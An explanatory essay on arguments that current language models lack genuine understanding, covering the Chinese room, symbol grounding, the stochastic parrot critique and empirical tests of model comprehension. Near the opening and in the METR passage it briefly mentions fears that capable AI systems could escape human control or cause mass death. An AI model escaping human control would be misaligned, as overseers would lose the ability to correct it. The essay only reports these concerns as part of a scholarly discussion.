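# Arguments that current AI systems lack genuine understanding, and the dangers claimed from that

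## What does it mean to say that an AI system does not understand?

Many critics of AI hold that today's systems produce convincing language without understanding it, and that this is dangerous because people trust them anyway. They mostly mean language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, which people now use for medical advice, legal research, computer code and company. The claim is hard to assess because the people who study understanding do not agree on what the word means. Keyon Vafa, a Harvard researcher who tests what AI models have learned, said of his field in Harvard's *Does AI understand?* that "there's definitely no consensus".

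Other researchers fear that very capable AI systems might kill people in large numbers or escape human control. Their arguments start from what a system can do and what its behaviour aims at, and mostly leave aside whether it understands anything.

### How a language model is made

A language model is a neural network, a very large mathematical function whose output depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. It works on tokens, which are words, pieces of words and punctuation marks. *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) gives the example of "unhappiness", which a common scheme splits into "un", "h" and "appiness". The network turns each token into a list of numbers, then adjusts each list layer by layer based on the tokens before it, so that "bat" loses its associations with animals if "baseball" came earlier. Finally, it assigns a probability to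 every token that could come next.

Given the prompt "The capital of the state that contains Dallas is", a trained model might give "Austin" a probability of 0.9 and "Houston" 0.03, and spread the rest over thousands of other tokens (the figures are illustrative). The surrounding software picks a token, usually a likely one, adds it to the text and runs the network again. Researchers who traced a similar question through Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku found that the network first got from Dallas to Texas, and then from Texas to Austin. "It predicts the next token" therefore correctly describes the model's output, but not how the network produces it.

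Training begins with an enormous amount of text, much of it from the internet. At each position in the text, the network assigns probabilities to the possible next tokens and receives a penalty of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. With natural logarithms, the penalty is about 0.1 if the network gave that token a probability of 90 per cent, and about 4.6 if it gave it 1 per cent. An automatic procedure then adjusts the weights to reduce the average penalty. The penalty depends on what people wrote, so it reflects what is true only to the extent that they wrote the truth.

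Developers then train the same network further. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, human raters judge its answers, and training makes the kind they prefer more likely. Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, warns against picturing this as a filter on top of a neutral core, since it changes the same weights that hold the model's knowledge and skills. In a later kind of training, developers give the model problems, let it write out its working before it answers, and reinforce the working that led to correct answers. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* points out that mathematics and programming suit this method because a computer can check the results. This stage matters for the whole debate because it rewards correct answers, whereas earlier training rewarded resemblance to human text.

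A developer can also wrap the model in software that treats some of its output as commands, such as database queries, and feeds the results back in as new text. A model that takes such actions over many steps is an agent. Lin cites a system that gave a language model access to genetics databases. It scored 0.83 on a test of genomics questions, while models without such tools scored between 0.00 and 0.44. Anyone who claims that "the model" cannot do something therefore needs to specify whether they mean the network alone or the network with its tools.

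### Four senses of "understand"

Suppose a man who takes simvastatin, a cholesterol drug, asks a chatbot whether he can also take the antibiotic clarithromycin. The chatbot tells him not to, explaining that the antibiotic blocks a liver enzyme that breaks down simvastatin, so simvastatin builds up in the blood and can destroy muscle tissue. The answer is correct, but does the chatbot understand the interaction?

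The question could be about functional understanding, which means having inner models of a subject that support correct explanation, inference and action across new cases. One correct answer is weak evidence of that, because the chatbot might have reproduced a sentence from its training text. A better test changes the case, for example by supposing that the antibiotic did not affect that enzyme, or that the body cleared the cholesterol drug by another route. A system with functional understanding should get those cases right too.

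*Machine understanding* (Chen, Grimm and colleagues, 2026), a review by researchers in psychology, philosophy and computer science, illustrates the question with a simpler case, in which two programs predict how far an object falls in a given time. One looks the answer up in a table of past measurements and gets 83 per cent of a test right, but it has no answer for times missing from the table. The other computes *d* = ½*gt*², which ignores air resistance, and gets 76 per cent. Someone who thinks that understanding consists in test performance must prefer the table, while someone who thinks that performance is only evidence of what goes on inside will prefer the formula, because it captures how distance depends on time.

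Definitions of functional understanding usually include both an internal model and performance. In *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, Freeborn (2026) proposes that a system understands a property of something when it contains an adequate internal model that tracks real regularities, is stably connected to the thing it models, and supports reliable prediction. Freeborn thinks current systems often meet that standard, though in a fragmented way that falls short of scientific understanding. This kind of understanding comes in degrees, and a system can understand a lot about pharmacology but very little about a subject that looks easier.

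The question could also be about grounding, the connection between a symbol and the thing it refers to. The chatbot has no muscles, though its training text contains the words "muscle pain" many thousands of times. Cheryl Chen, a philosopher at Harvard (not the Chen of *Machine understanding*), holds that for genuine understanding "you need to be kind of embedded in the world", and that ChatGPT is not. Some philosophers reply that the words are still connected to the world through the people who wrote them, much as a person today can refer to Napoleon without having met him. Their opponents say this connection requires contact through senses and movement, or an intention to communicate. Asking the chatbot harder questions about enzymes will not settle the disagreement, because it concerns where the chatbot's words came from, and two systems with different histories could give identical answers.

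A further kind, conscious understanding, is grasping a meaning with some accompanying experience or awareness. To illustrate what experience might add, Chen and colleagues describe a person who knows that the Sun is 1,300,000 times the size of the Earth but still learns something on seeing the two represented by a bowling ball and a peppercorn. Philosophers disagree about whether experience adds a deeper understanding, a different kind of understanding, or only a feeling that accompanies it. There is no accepted way to measure experience, and people's sense of having understood something is a poor guide to whether they have.

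In everyday life, people who complain that a machine "doesn't understand" often mean instead that it lacks the judgment of someone who cares about the outcome and answers for it. A pharmacist who sees the two prescriptions together will ring the doctor, partly out of concern for the patient and partly because a mistake could end the pharmacist's career, a risk the chatbot does not face. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, which Lin discusses, a Canadian tribunal held the airline liable for false information from its chatbot and rejected the suggestion that the chatbot could itself be responsible. The ruling does not settle whether a machine could ever care.

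A person or system can understand in some of these senses but not others. The chatbot might pass every functional test on the two drugs yet have no experience and no stake in the patient's health. A nurse who once watched a patient's muscles break down knows what the words refer to, feels how serious they are and is accountable for her work, but may not know why the antibiotic caused it. People who use different senses can agree on every fact about a system and still disagree about whether it understands. Chen and colleagues imagine four scientists in that position, arguing over whether an AI system understands anxiety, and note that their disagreement could determine whether people let an AI psychiatrist prescribe drugs.

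### Strong AI and capable AI

The phrase "strong AI" causes a similar confusion. The philosopher John Searle introduced it in 1980 for the thesis that a suitably programmed computer has a mind and understands. He set out to refute that thesis with the Chinese room, a thought experiment about a man who answers messages in Chinese by following a rule book. Others have since used the phrase to mean very powerful AI. But a machine that understands might not be much use for anything, and machines could outperform people at every intellectual task even if the thesis is false. Stratos Idreos, a computer scientist at Harvard, expects specialised models to help find cures for rare diseases even if they do not know what a disease is.

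It is easier to say what AI systems can do as of December 2026. METR, a nonprofit that tests them, measures a model's "time horizon", which *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) defined as the time people typically need for tasks that the model completes half the time. In March 2025 the longest time horizon was about an hour. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and found that horizons on METR's largely software tasks double about every 3.6 months. On coding and optimisation, the models usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested, and AI systems proved major open results in mathematics during 2026. The models do less well at work that calls for judgment, though they are improving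 at that too. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

A time horizon of 27 hours means that a model completes half the tasks that would take a person 27 hours, not that it can be left alone for that long. The scale is also uneven. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that, among tasks that take a person between 2 and 30 minutes, longer ones are hardly any more difficult for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. The trend is more certain than any single horizon estimate. In *Robustness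 check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), allowing for uncertainty in the human times changed the doubling time by less than 10 per cent, but a systematic error in those times could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 either way. Results like these are evidence about functional understanding, but they have no bearing on whether the systems experience anything or can be held accountable for what they do.

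### From missing understanding to harm

Catastrophic risk is the risk of mass death, a lasting loss of human control, or human extinction. It is one of the things METR tests for. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5 as a step towards judging whether new models pose a risk of "catastrophic loss of control".

Critics who base their warnings on AI's lack of understanding usually have in mind harms that fall short of catastrophe as defined above. A model may state something false as fact, which researchers call a hallucination, and someone may act on it. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, makes that more likely. Users may credit a program with understanding because it converses fluently, which is called the ELIZA effect after a 1960s chatbot. People may also lose a skill because a machine now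 does the task, which is called deskilling. Some of these harms kill people. The man could have died if the chatbot had told him that his two drugs were safe together.

The critics' reasoning has four steps:

1. The system does not understand what it produces.
2. It seems to understand.
3. People therefore trust what it tells them, or hand it tasks that need understanding.
4. Harm follows.

Each step can fail separately. The opening claim may be true only in some senses of "understand", or only for some subjects. The second step depends on the user, because a programmer who has watched a model break working code may have no illusions about the model.

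Trusting people because they seem to understand usually works. A law graduate who passes the bar exam very probably has the knowledge and general ability it tests. Chen and colleagues note that GPT-4, an OpenAI model released in 2023, scored in the top 10 per cent on that exam with no experience of legal practice and perhaps without the ability to generalise that the exam detects in humans. Trust based on the score could then be misplaced. But people do not always extend that trust. In a randomised trial from 2024 that Lin describes, GPT-4 alone beat doctors with conventional resources by 16 percentage points on diagnostic reasoning, while doctors with access to GPT-4 beat them by only 2, a difference that was not statistically significant. The doctors with access clearly did not just copy GPT-4's answers, though they might have scored better on this test if they had.

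Trusting a system doesn't always lead to harm, because the system may be right. Harm can also occur without the earlier steps. An employer can impose a system that nobody trusts, and a system that understood pharmacology perfectly could still help a poisoner.

The argument also has to use "understand" in the same sense throughout, and this is where it most often fails. A critic who means that the system lacks conscious experience still has to explain why that would make its advice about two drugs less accurate. A critic who means that it lacks functional understanding can easily explain the bad advice, but experiments can test that claim and better systems could make it false. If the critic means that the system lacks accountability, greater accuracy doesn't solve the problem. A hospital that lets a flawless system make the final decision on prescriptions still has to decide who answers to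 the patient.

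## What are the arguments that these systems cannot understand?

Some philosophers argue that no computer program could understand anything, however well it performs. Others object only to systems that learned language from text, and allow that a system that could see and handle objects, or one trained differently, might understand.

### The Chinese room

Searle developed the Chinese room in response to programs that Roger Schank and colleagues at Yale had written to answer questions about short stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, is served one burned to a crisp and storms out without paying. Asked whether he ate it, people say no, although the story never mentions it. Schank's programs could answer such questions too, because they contained a "script", a stored outline of what usually happens in restaurants. Enthusiasts concluded that the computer literally understood the story.

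Searle (1980), in *Minds, brains, and programs*, tests this conclusion by imagining himself doing the computer's job. He knows no Chinese and is locked in a room with a batch of Chinese writing. He then receives a second batch, with rules in English for matching its symbols to those in the first by shape. A third batch comes with more English rules, which tell him what shapes to hand back. Unknown to him, the people outside call the three batches a script, a story and questions, the shapes he returns "answers", and the rules "the program". Eventually he gets so good at following the rules, and they get so good at writing them, that his answers are "absolutely indistinguishable from those of native Chinese speakers".

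The people outside also ask Searle questions in English, which he answers as any English speaker would. His answers in the two languages look equally good to them, but he understands the English and only matches shapes in Chinese. Since the computer has nothing that he lacks, Searle concludes that it doesn't understand Chinese either. He says its understanding is zero, rather than partial like his own understanding of German.

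The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *The Chinese Room Argument* gives the logic in three lines. If strong AI is true, there is a program that gives an understanding of Chinese to anything that runs it. Searle could run that program without coming to understand Chinese. So strong AI is false. In 1984 Searle set out a more general argument, with these premises:

1. Programs are purely syntactic, meaning that they specify what to do with symbols according to their form, whatever the symbols mean.
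2. Human minds have semantic content: thoughts are about things.
3. Syntax by itself does not suffice for semantics.

The Chinese room thought experiment is meant to support the premise that syntax does not suffice for semantics. The argument's conclusion is that running a program is not enough to produce a mind.

Searle accepted that machines can think, since he regarded the brain as a machine. He allowed that a device made of other materials might think too if it had the same causal powers as a brain. He thought only research could settle whether other materials could have those powers, as with the question of whether something could photosynthesise without chlorophyll's chemistry.

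The argument applies to language models as well as to Schank's hand-written scripts. A language model does arithmetic on long lists of numbers, and a person with a pencil could do the same arithmetic without knowing what it was about. A model with 100 billion weights needs roughly 200 billion additions and multiplications to produce one token, so a person doing one operation per second would need more than 6,000 years per token.

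### Replies to Searle

According to the systems reply, the man in the room is only one part of a larger system, which also includes the rule book, the stored symbols and the scratch paper, and the whole system understands Chinese. Searle responded by imagining that the man memorises everything and does all the steps in his head. The whole system is now inside the man, yet he still doesn't know the Chinese word for hamburger. Searle also thought the reply would attribute understanding to things that nobody thinks understand, such as his stomach, because someone could describe the way it takes things in, processes them and gives things out as information processing.

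This answer assumes that any understanding in the man's head would be his, which the philosopher David Cole disputes. If someone outside asks in Chinese "How tall are you?" or "What did you have for breakfast?", the answers will not describe Searle's height or breakfast, and nothing he believes or remembers will affect them. Cole concludes that if running the program creates any understanding, it belongs to someone other than Searle, so Searle's ignorance of Chinese is no evidence against it. Paul and Patricia Churchland, philosophers who work on the brain, argue similarly that no neuron in a person's head understands English, though the whole brain does.

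This objection is a serious problem for Searle's inference but less of one for his conclusion. The only reason to believe in the second mind is that the Chinese answers are good, and the two sides disagree about whether good answers are enough to show understanding.

Defenders of the robot reply concede that a program cut off from the world understands nothing. They propose putting the computer in a body with cameras and arms, so that it can learn what a hamburger is by seeing and handling one. Searle asks us to suppose that some of the symbols reaching him come from a camera, and that some he sends out move the robot's legs. He would know neither fact, and would still be matching shapes. He adds that anyone who makes this reply has already given up strong AI, because they admit that symbol manipulation is not enough on its own. Jerry Fodor, a leading defender of the view that thinking is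 computation, agreed that running the right program is not enough. But he said that Searle had ruled out only one kind of connection between symbols and the world, the kind that passes through a man reading instructions, and that other kinds might work.

Searle considers a program that copies every nerve firing in the brain of a Chinese speaker. He replaces the nerves with water pipes and has the man open and close valves as the program directs, until Chinese answers come out at the far end. He says that neither the man nor the plumbing understands Chinese. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that this changes the argument. The man now only turns valves, so his ignorance of Chinese shows little, and the argument depends on our feeling that plumbing cannot understand.

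Critics test that feeling with a version in which surgeons replace a Chinese speaker's failing neurons one at a time with artificial ones that respond in exactly the same way, until none of the originals are left. The patient goes on saying the same things. If the replacements only run a program and lack the brain's special causal powers, Searle has to accept the strange, though not contradictory, result that the patient stops understanding somewhere along the way, suddenly or by degrees, and that nobody outside can tell.

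The other-minds reply holds that we credit people with understanding because of what they say and do, so a computer that does equally well should get the same credit. Searle answers that his question is what he attributes to people when he says they understand, not how he knows that they do. He argues that what he attributes to them cannot be just computation and its output, because the Chinese room has both without understanding. This assumes that the room does not understand, which is disputed. Another difficulty is that if two speakers behaved identically in every situation and only one of them understood, no observer could find out which, and natural selection could not have favoured the one who did. Asking them would not help either. In 2024 ChatGPT told a questioner that it understood English words, and minutes later said that it lacked genuine comprehension.

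Daniel Dennett, another philosopher, complained that the room is an "intuition pump", a story that produces a strong gut feeling which readers mistake for the result of an argument. Readers picture a man with a manageable rule book and conclude that nothing in the room understands Chinese. But a program that could discuss anything in Chinese would contain an enormous amount of knowledge about the world, organised in many layers, and nobody can picture 6,000 years of arithmetic per token. The Churchlands compared the argument to waving a magnet in a dark room, seeing no light and declaring that light cannot be electromagnetic waves. Light does consist of electromagnetic waves, but a person would have to wave the magnet about 450 trillion times a second to see any.

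The comparison shows that an intuition about a slow, simplified case can be badly wrong, but it doesn't show that this intuition is wrong. Physicists had separate evidence about what light is, whereas nobody has a comparably well-supported theory of understanding from which to predict what the room would produce at full speed.

Philosophers also dispute whether a running program is only syntax. A program printed on paper does nothing, but a computer running it is a physical machine in which some voltages cause others. David Chalmers, a philosopher of mind, parodied Searle's argument by reasoning that recipes are syntactic, syntax is not sufficient for crumbliness, and cakes are crumbly, so following a recipe is not enough to make a cake. Searle could reply that the man in the room is also a physical system running the program, and he doesn't understand Chinese. The argument then returns to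 whether the man's ignorance shows that running a program isn't enough for understanding.

The Chinese room is therefore a good argument against inferring understanding from conversation alone, but a much weaker argument that no program could ever understand. How persuasive it is also depends on what "understand" means. By 2010 Searle was saying that his conclusion concerned consciousness as well as intentionality, the philosophical term for the way thoughts are about things. Readers who think understanding requires experience will find the argument more persuasive than readers who have functional understanding in mind, because Searle grants that the room shows all the outward signs of functional understanding.

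### A machine that looks everything up

Ned Block was among the first to raise the systems reply against Searle, but he agreed that good conversation does not guarantee intelligence. His *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) argues against the idea that a system is intelligent if it would respond sensibly to anything anyone might say to it.

Block's counterexample is a machine that only looks up answers. Because a one-hour conversation can contain only so many words, the number of possible conversations is finite. Programmers list all those in which one party replies sensibly throughout. When a judge types a remark, the machine finds a listed conversation that opens with it and prints the next line. When the judge types again, the machine finds one that begins with all three lines so far and prints the fourth. It can continue this way for the full hour. Block argues that whatever intelligence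 the conversation shows belongs to the programmers, because they worked out every reply in advance.

Nobody could build such a machine. If the judge's opening remark has 20 words, each chosen from 10,000, there are 10⁸⁰ possible remarks, about as many as there are atoms in the observable universe. But Block's argument requires only that the machine be possible in principle. A question about a missing time exposed the table of falling times that Chen and colleagues describe. Block's table has no gaps, so if it lacks intelligence, the reason must be how it produces its answers.

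He claims only that some inner workings rule out intelligence, not that intelligence requires human-like processing. He imagines Martians who behave as people do, write for our journals and make films we enjoy, but whose minds turn out to work on quite different principles. Calling them unintelligent, he says, would be "crude human chauvinism". The philosopher Hanoch Ben-Yami rejects even the claim that some inner workings rule out intelligence. He argues in *Behaviorism and psychologism* (2005) that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not the process behind it, shows its lack of intelligence.

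A language model can't be a lookup table of this kind, though critics sometimes talk as if it were one, because 100 billion weights have nowhere near enough room to store a reply to each possible remark. A model that answers new remarks sensibly must be computing something more compact than a list. That might be an accurate model of the subject, rough shortcuts, or some mixture of these with memorised text. Block's argument gives researchers a reason to look inside and find out, which is far easier to do with language models than with people.

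### Skill and the body

Hubert Dreyfus, Searle's colleague at Berkeley, had criticised AI on different grounds since the 1960s. In *What Computers Can't Do* (1972) he argued that human intelligence depends on intuition and practical skill that people cannot spell out as rules. A cyclist, for example, leans into a bend without consulting a rule and could not state one accurately if asked. Programs built from explicit rules would therefore miss most of what people know.

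Dreyfus's argument was a good criticism of the AI of his time, in which programmers wrote the rules. It applies less well to neural networks, which pick up habits from examples, somewhat as Dreyfus thought people do. But he also held that people acquire their background knowledge by living in the world with a body. Language models learn about activities such as cycling mostly from written descriptions.

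### Learning from text alone

In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad asked how symbols inside a machine could mean anything to the machine itself. He called this the symbol grounding problem and illustrated it with a dictionary that explains Chinese words only in Chinese, so that looking up a character leads only to more characters. Someone who already spoke another language might work out the meanings by guessing what the writers were likely to be talking about, as scholars have done with ancient scripts, but a learner with no first language would have no basis for guessing.

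The dictionary is useful to Chinese readers, but they supply the meaning. *Not Cheating on the Turing Test* (2022) describes the meaning of such symbols as "parasitic on the meanings in our heads".

Harnad thought the problem could be solved, and *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) sets out his solution. A system's senses give it something like copies of the objects in front of it. It learns to detect the features of those copies that distinguish one category from another, and attaches names to the categories. These names are grounded, and the system can build the rest of its vocabulary by combining them. In Harnad's example, a creature that can already recognise horses and stripes can learn from words alone that a zebra is a striped horse.

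Harnad's objection builds on Searle's Chinese room but is quite different from Searle's own. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) notes that Harnad directed his argument at AI that manipulates symbols by rule, and suggested combining such systems with neural networks. Searle's argument also covers neural networks, and he held that adding a camera would not give a system understanding.

In *Climbing towards NLU* (2020), the computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller applied the grounding problem to language models. They define meaning as the relation between a piece of language and what the speaker wants to convey by it, which usually concerns something outside language. To argue that text alone cannot teach this relation, they imagine two English speakers stranded on separate islands who message each other through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable.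 It has never seen the islands, but it becomes good at predicting how each person will respond, and one day it starts answering in place of one of them.

The octopus handles small talk well because it has picked up the pattern of many similar exchanges. Then the person at the other end writes that a bear is attacking and asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks. The octopus doesn't know what bears or sticks are, so it can't work out what would help. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) summarises Bender and Koller's conclusion that a system that learns from linguistic form alone cannot learn meaning, no matter how large it gets.

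The story contains two claims. One is that the octopus does not know what the words refer to, and the other is that this ignorance will eventually show in its answers. The first could be true even if the second is false. The octopus had only two people's messages to learn from, whereas a language model's training text includes ranger leaflets, hunters' memoirs and accounts by survivors of bear attacks. Today's chatbots give sensible advice about bears. Bender and Koller's defenders can reply that the chatbots draw on answers other people worked out, and would fail in a sufficiently new emergency. That reply is reasonable, but it would be much stronger if the defenders said beforehand which emergencies would count as new.

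The phrase "stochastic parrot" ("stochastic" means involving chance) comes from *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper by Bender, Timnit Gebru and two colleagues that is mainly about the harms of building ever larger language models. The paper describes a language model as a system that stitches together pieces of language according to how likely they are to occur together, without reference to meaning.

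Bender, Gebru and their colleagues base their reasoning on communicative intent. When a pharmacist says "don't take these together", she has something to get across and some idea of what the patient already knows. The patient works out what she means partly by considering what she is trying to tell him. People interpret a chatbot's output the same way, because they can hardly read a sentence otherwise, but according to this argument the output has no intent behind it and is not grounded in any model of the world or of the reader's state of mind.

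Researchers can test the claim that a network has no model of the world by looking for one inside it. It is less clear what evidence would settle whether a system has communicative intent. Developers train chatbots to give helpful answers. One philosopher might call the result a simple kind of intent, while another would say that a system with nothing it wants to convey cannot have intent.

Lakel (2025), in *From LLM to LDM*, objects to critics' description of the training text as "form without meaning". Lakel argues that millions of people with bodies and a place in society wrote it, and that it preserves a good deal of how they see and reason about the world. A ship's log, for example, contains information about the weather even for a reader who has never been to sea. This is a good answer to the claim that text contains no information about the world, but Harnad would still ask how a reader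 who had never experienced weather could tell what the log was about.

### Could words get their meaning from text?

Words may not need to be attached to things one by one. Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill argued in 2022 that the meaning of a concept lies largely in its relations to other concepts. "Kiwi" gets much of its meaning from its links to "bird" and "flightless", which have links of their own. Van Duijn and colleagues give "justice", "prime number" and "quark" as examples of concepts that nobody learns by direct perception. If relations like these make up meaning, text is a good place to learn them, and someone could learn more from Harnad's dictionary than it seems.

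The proposal works better for "prime number" than for "left". A reader without a body could learn from text that left is the opposite of right and that most people's hearts lie slightly to the left, and still not know which side is left. So relations between words may supply a great deal of meaning but not all of it, and how much is missing probably varies by subject. That would fit the idea that functional understanding comes in degrees.

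Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen developed the Napoleon reply in 2024. A speaker can refer to Napoleon without having met him because the speaker's community has a history of using his name. Language models learn from that community's writing, so their words might refer in the same way. For the reply to work, a model must count as a member of the community, and it is unclear whether learning from the community's writing is enough for that.

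In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière argue that a model's connection to the world depends on its history. On their account, an internal state represents something if it carries information about that thing through a chain of causes, and if the system kept the state because carrying that information was useful. Training text can meet the first condition, since bears caused people to write what they did about bears. The second is harder to meet through ordinary text prediction, which rewards the network for matching text whether or not the text is accurate. Reinforcement learning from human feedback helps, they argue, because raters prefer true answers, so training favours internal states that track the facts.

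This is the most detailed attempt to show that a chatbot's words could be about the world in their own right. It relies on a theory of meaning that Searle rejected, though many philosophers accept some version of it. Raters also reward what looks true to them, so the connection between the chatbot's words and the world is limited by what the raters know.

Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever go much further in *Going Whole Hog* (2025). They argue that advanced language models have understanding, beliefs, desires, knowledge and intentions, but leave consciousness aside. They start from what anyone can observe, such as models answering questions and making suggestions, rather than from a theory of mind or from how the network computes. They then argue from one ability to the next. A system that answers questions knows things, a system that knows things has beliefs, and so on. They think saying that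 a model is "just" predicting tokens is no better than saying that a person is just a collection of cells. When critics say that a model lacks something necessary, such as a body, Cappelen and Dever reply either that the model has it or that some people lack it too and still think. They also point out that people can make mistakes and still understand.

The argument depends on its first step. Block's lookup table would also produce what look like answers and suggestions. Cappelen and Dever could fairly say that no real system works that way, and that we don't inspect people's brains before agreeing that they have answered a question. But behaviour is evidence of understanding only if the inner process behind it is suitable. With people, we also have long experience of how a good answer in one case goes with good answers in others. Our experience with language models is short and, so far,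 mixed.

Ellie Pavlick, a computer scientist, argued in 2023 that researchers should study whether a model's internal representations have the structure that grounding is supposed to provide, rather than rely on thought experiments alone. Argument had not brought the field to agreement. In a 2022 survey of language-technology researchers that van Duijn and colleagues cite, about half agreed that a model trained only on text could understand language in some non-trivial sense.

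### What images, tools and reinforcement learning change

Bender and Koller's argument is about systems trained only on text, but the leading models now also process images and often sound. A model that learns from captioned photographs links the word "bear" to patterns of light that real bears produced, which is close to the solution Harnad proposed. On Searle's view, the images would only be more numbers sent into the room, like the input from the robot's camera. Mollo and Millière think that images and bodies are neither necessary nor sufficient for a system's words to refer to things. They think reference depends on whether training made the system's internal states track the world.

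Tools give a model feedback on its actions. Van Duijn and colleagues describe an agent that writes code and sees whether it runs, or deletes a file and then cannot open it. This ties words such as "delete" to consequences and weakens the comparison with an octopus that could only listen in. They also note that the feedback mostly reaches the model as more text, that it changes the weights only if developers train on the results, and that the agent cannot be hurt by its mistakes in any ordinary sense. To their knowledge, nobody has tested whether acting this way changes how a model represents the meaning of its words.

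The gain is likely to vary by subject. Files exist inside computers, so an agent's contact with them is about as direct as a programmer's. But working with files doesn't bring the agent any closer to knowing what muscle pain is.

When models are trained by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, imitating people is no longer enough to earn the reward. Kempt and Lavie (2026), in *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning!*, argue that the parrot metaphor no longer fits models trained to reason in steps, even if it suited earlier ones. Unlike parrots, these models try out approaches, find some of their own errors and build on what they have written. Kempt and Lavie still think that the models lack grounding and common sense, and that this makes their reasoning brittle.

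Success in mathematics is strong evidence against the idea that these systems only recombine phrases. It is weaker evidence about grounding, because nobody can see or touch a prime number, and a mathematician arguably has no better contact with one than a machine does.

### Which arguments predict mistakes?

In the Chinese room argument, Searle assumes that the man's answers are perfect, because his point is that even perfect answers would not show understanding. So nobody can use the argument to show that a chatbot will make mistakes. If a chatbot wrongly tells a patient that simvastatin and clarithromycin are safe together, the error needs another explanation, because on Searle's view the chatbot would have understood just as little had it answered correctly. For the same reason, no improvement in AI can refute him.

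The arguments about learning from text make testable predictions. Bender and Koller expected the octopus to fail when the bear appeared. Harnad doubted that a machine could keep up an unrestricted conversation without abilities that draw on the senses and movement. If they are right, models should do worse in situations that text does not describe, such as unfamiliar physical arrangements or problems that resemble common ones but have a different answer. Models that can see and act should do better there than models that only read. If models did well on such tests, a critic might respond that their words still do not refer to anything, however well they use them. That might be true, but it would no longer be a reason to expect bad advice.

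## What do tests and results show about how much these systems understand?

In most of the useful experiments on functional understanding, researchers take a task that models do well, alter it so that a memorised answer or a rough shortcut would fail, and test whether the models still succeed. Other researchers look inside the network for the inner model.

### Defining a concept and using it

Exams work on people because people misunderstand things in predictable ways. Someone who believes a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will get haikus wrong the same way every time, so a few questions will expose the mistake. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) bases a definition on this. A set of questions is a "keystone" for a concept if no person could answer all of them correctly and still misunderstand the concept. A model has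 "potemkin understanding", named after the Potemkin villages that were only facades, if it answers a keystone correctly but gets the concept wrong elsewhere.

"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" used a correct definition as its basic test of understanding. It tested seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2 per cent of the time. After a correct definition, they were asked to produce an example that met set conditions and to edit an example, and they failed 40 per cent of the time on each task. They also misjudged whether something was an example a little over a quarter of the time, where random guessing would be wrong half the time. GPT-4o, for instance, clearly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, wrote lines that did not rhyme, and then recognised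 that they did not.

Mancoridis and colleagues say that no human would give such a combination of answers. That is convincing for the rhyme but less so for some other tasks, and they did not test a comparison group of people. One task was to spot psychological biases in Reddit posts, and plenty of people who can define the sunk cost fallacy would miss it in a post.

They also had models produce an example of a concept and later judge whether it was one. On a scale where 0 means that a model always agreed with itself and 1 means that it did no better than chance, GPT-4o scored 0.64 and OpenAI's later o3-mini scored 0.03. But o3-mini did worse than GPT-4o on a broader test in which each model wrote new questions, answered them and marked its own answers. All these models date from 2024 or early 2025, so the rates are a poor guide to the models of late 2026. The more lasting lesson is that a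 correct definition is much weaker evidence of understanding in a model than in a student.

### Questions with a catch

Researchers can also change a test problem by adding an irrelevant detail. In *Jagged Intelligence* (The Yale Review, 2026), Melanie Mitchell, an AI researcher at the Santa Fe Institute, gives an example from a study by Apple researchers. Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's are smaller than average. He has 190 kiwis, because the small ones still count, but a model that subtracts the five gets 185. Several models did much worse on problems with details like this than on the same problems without them.

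In June 2025 Apple researchers reported that models trained to reason in steps failed completely on long enough versions of puzzles such as the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of discs one at a time. Critics replied that the models were running out of room to write, since a tower of 15 discs takes 32,767 moves, and that some of the study's river-crossing puzzles had no solution. Failing to write out that many moves is poor evidence that a system doesn't understand the method. The kiwi result is stronger evidence, because the extra detail made the problem only a few words longer.

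A similar question spread across social media in February 2026. Someone wants to wash a car, and the car wash is 50 metres away. Should they walk or drive? They should drive, because the car has to be there. The software company Opper put the question to 53 models ten times each, and only five were right every time, according to its *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, investigated what was going wrong in seven models whose weights are public. They varied the distance from 10 metres to 100 kilometres and calculated

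*s* = log *p*(walk) − log *p*(drive),

which is above zero when the model favours walking. If a model treated the need for the car as decisive, distance would make no difference, and a graph of *s* would be a flat line below zero. No model's line was flat. In all seven, *s* fell with distance along much the same curve as it did for a trip to a coffee shop, only lower. The need for the car counted as one consideration among others, and in six models the short distance outweighed it. Those six switched to driving somewhere between 200 metres and 3 kilometres. The seventh, GPT-OSS-120B, gave the right answer for a poor reason, which is that it barely favours walking even to a coffee shop 10 metres away.

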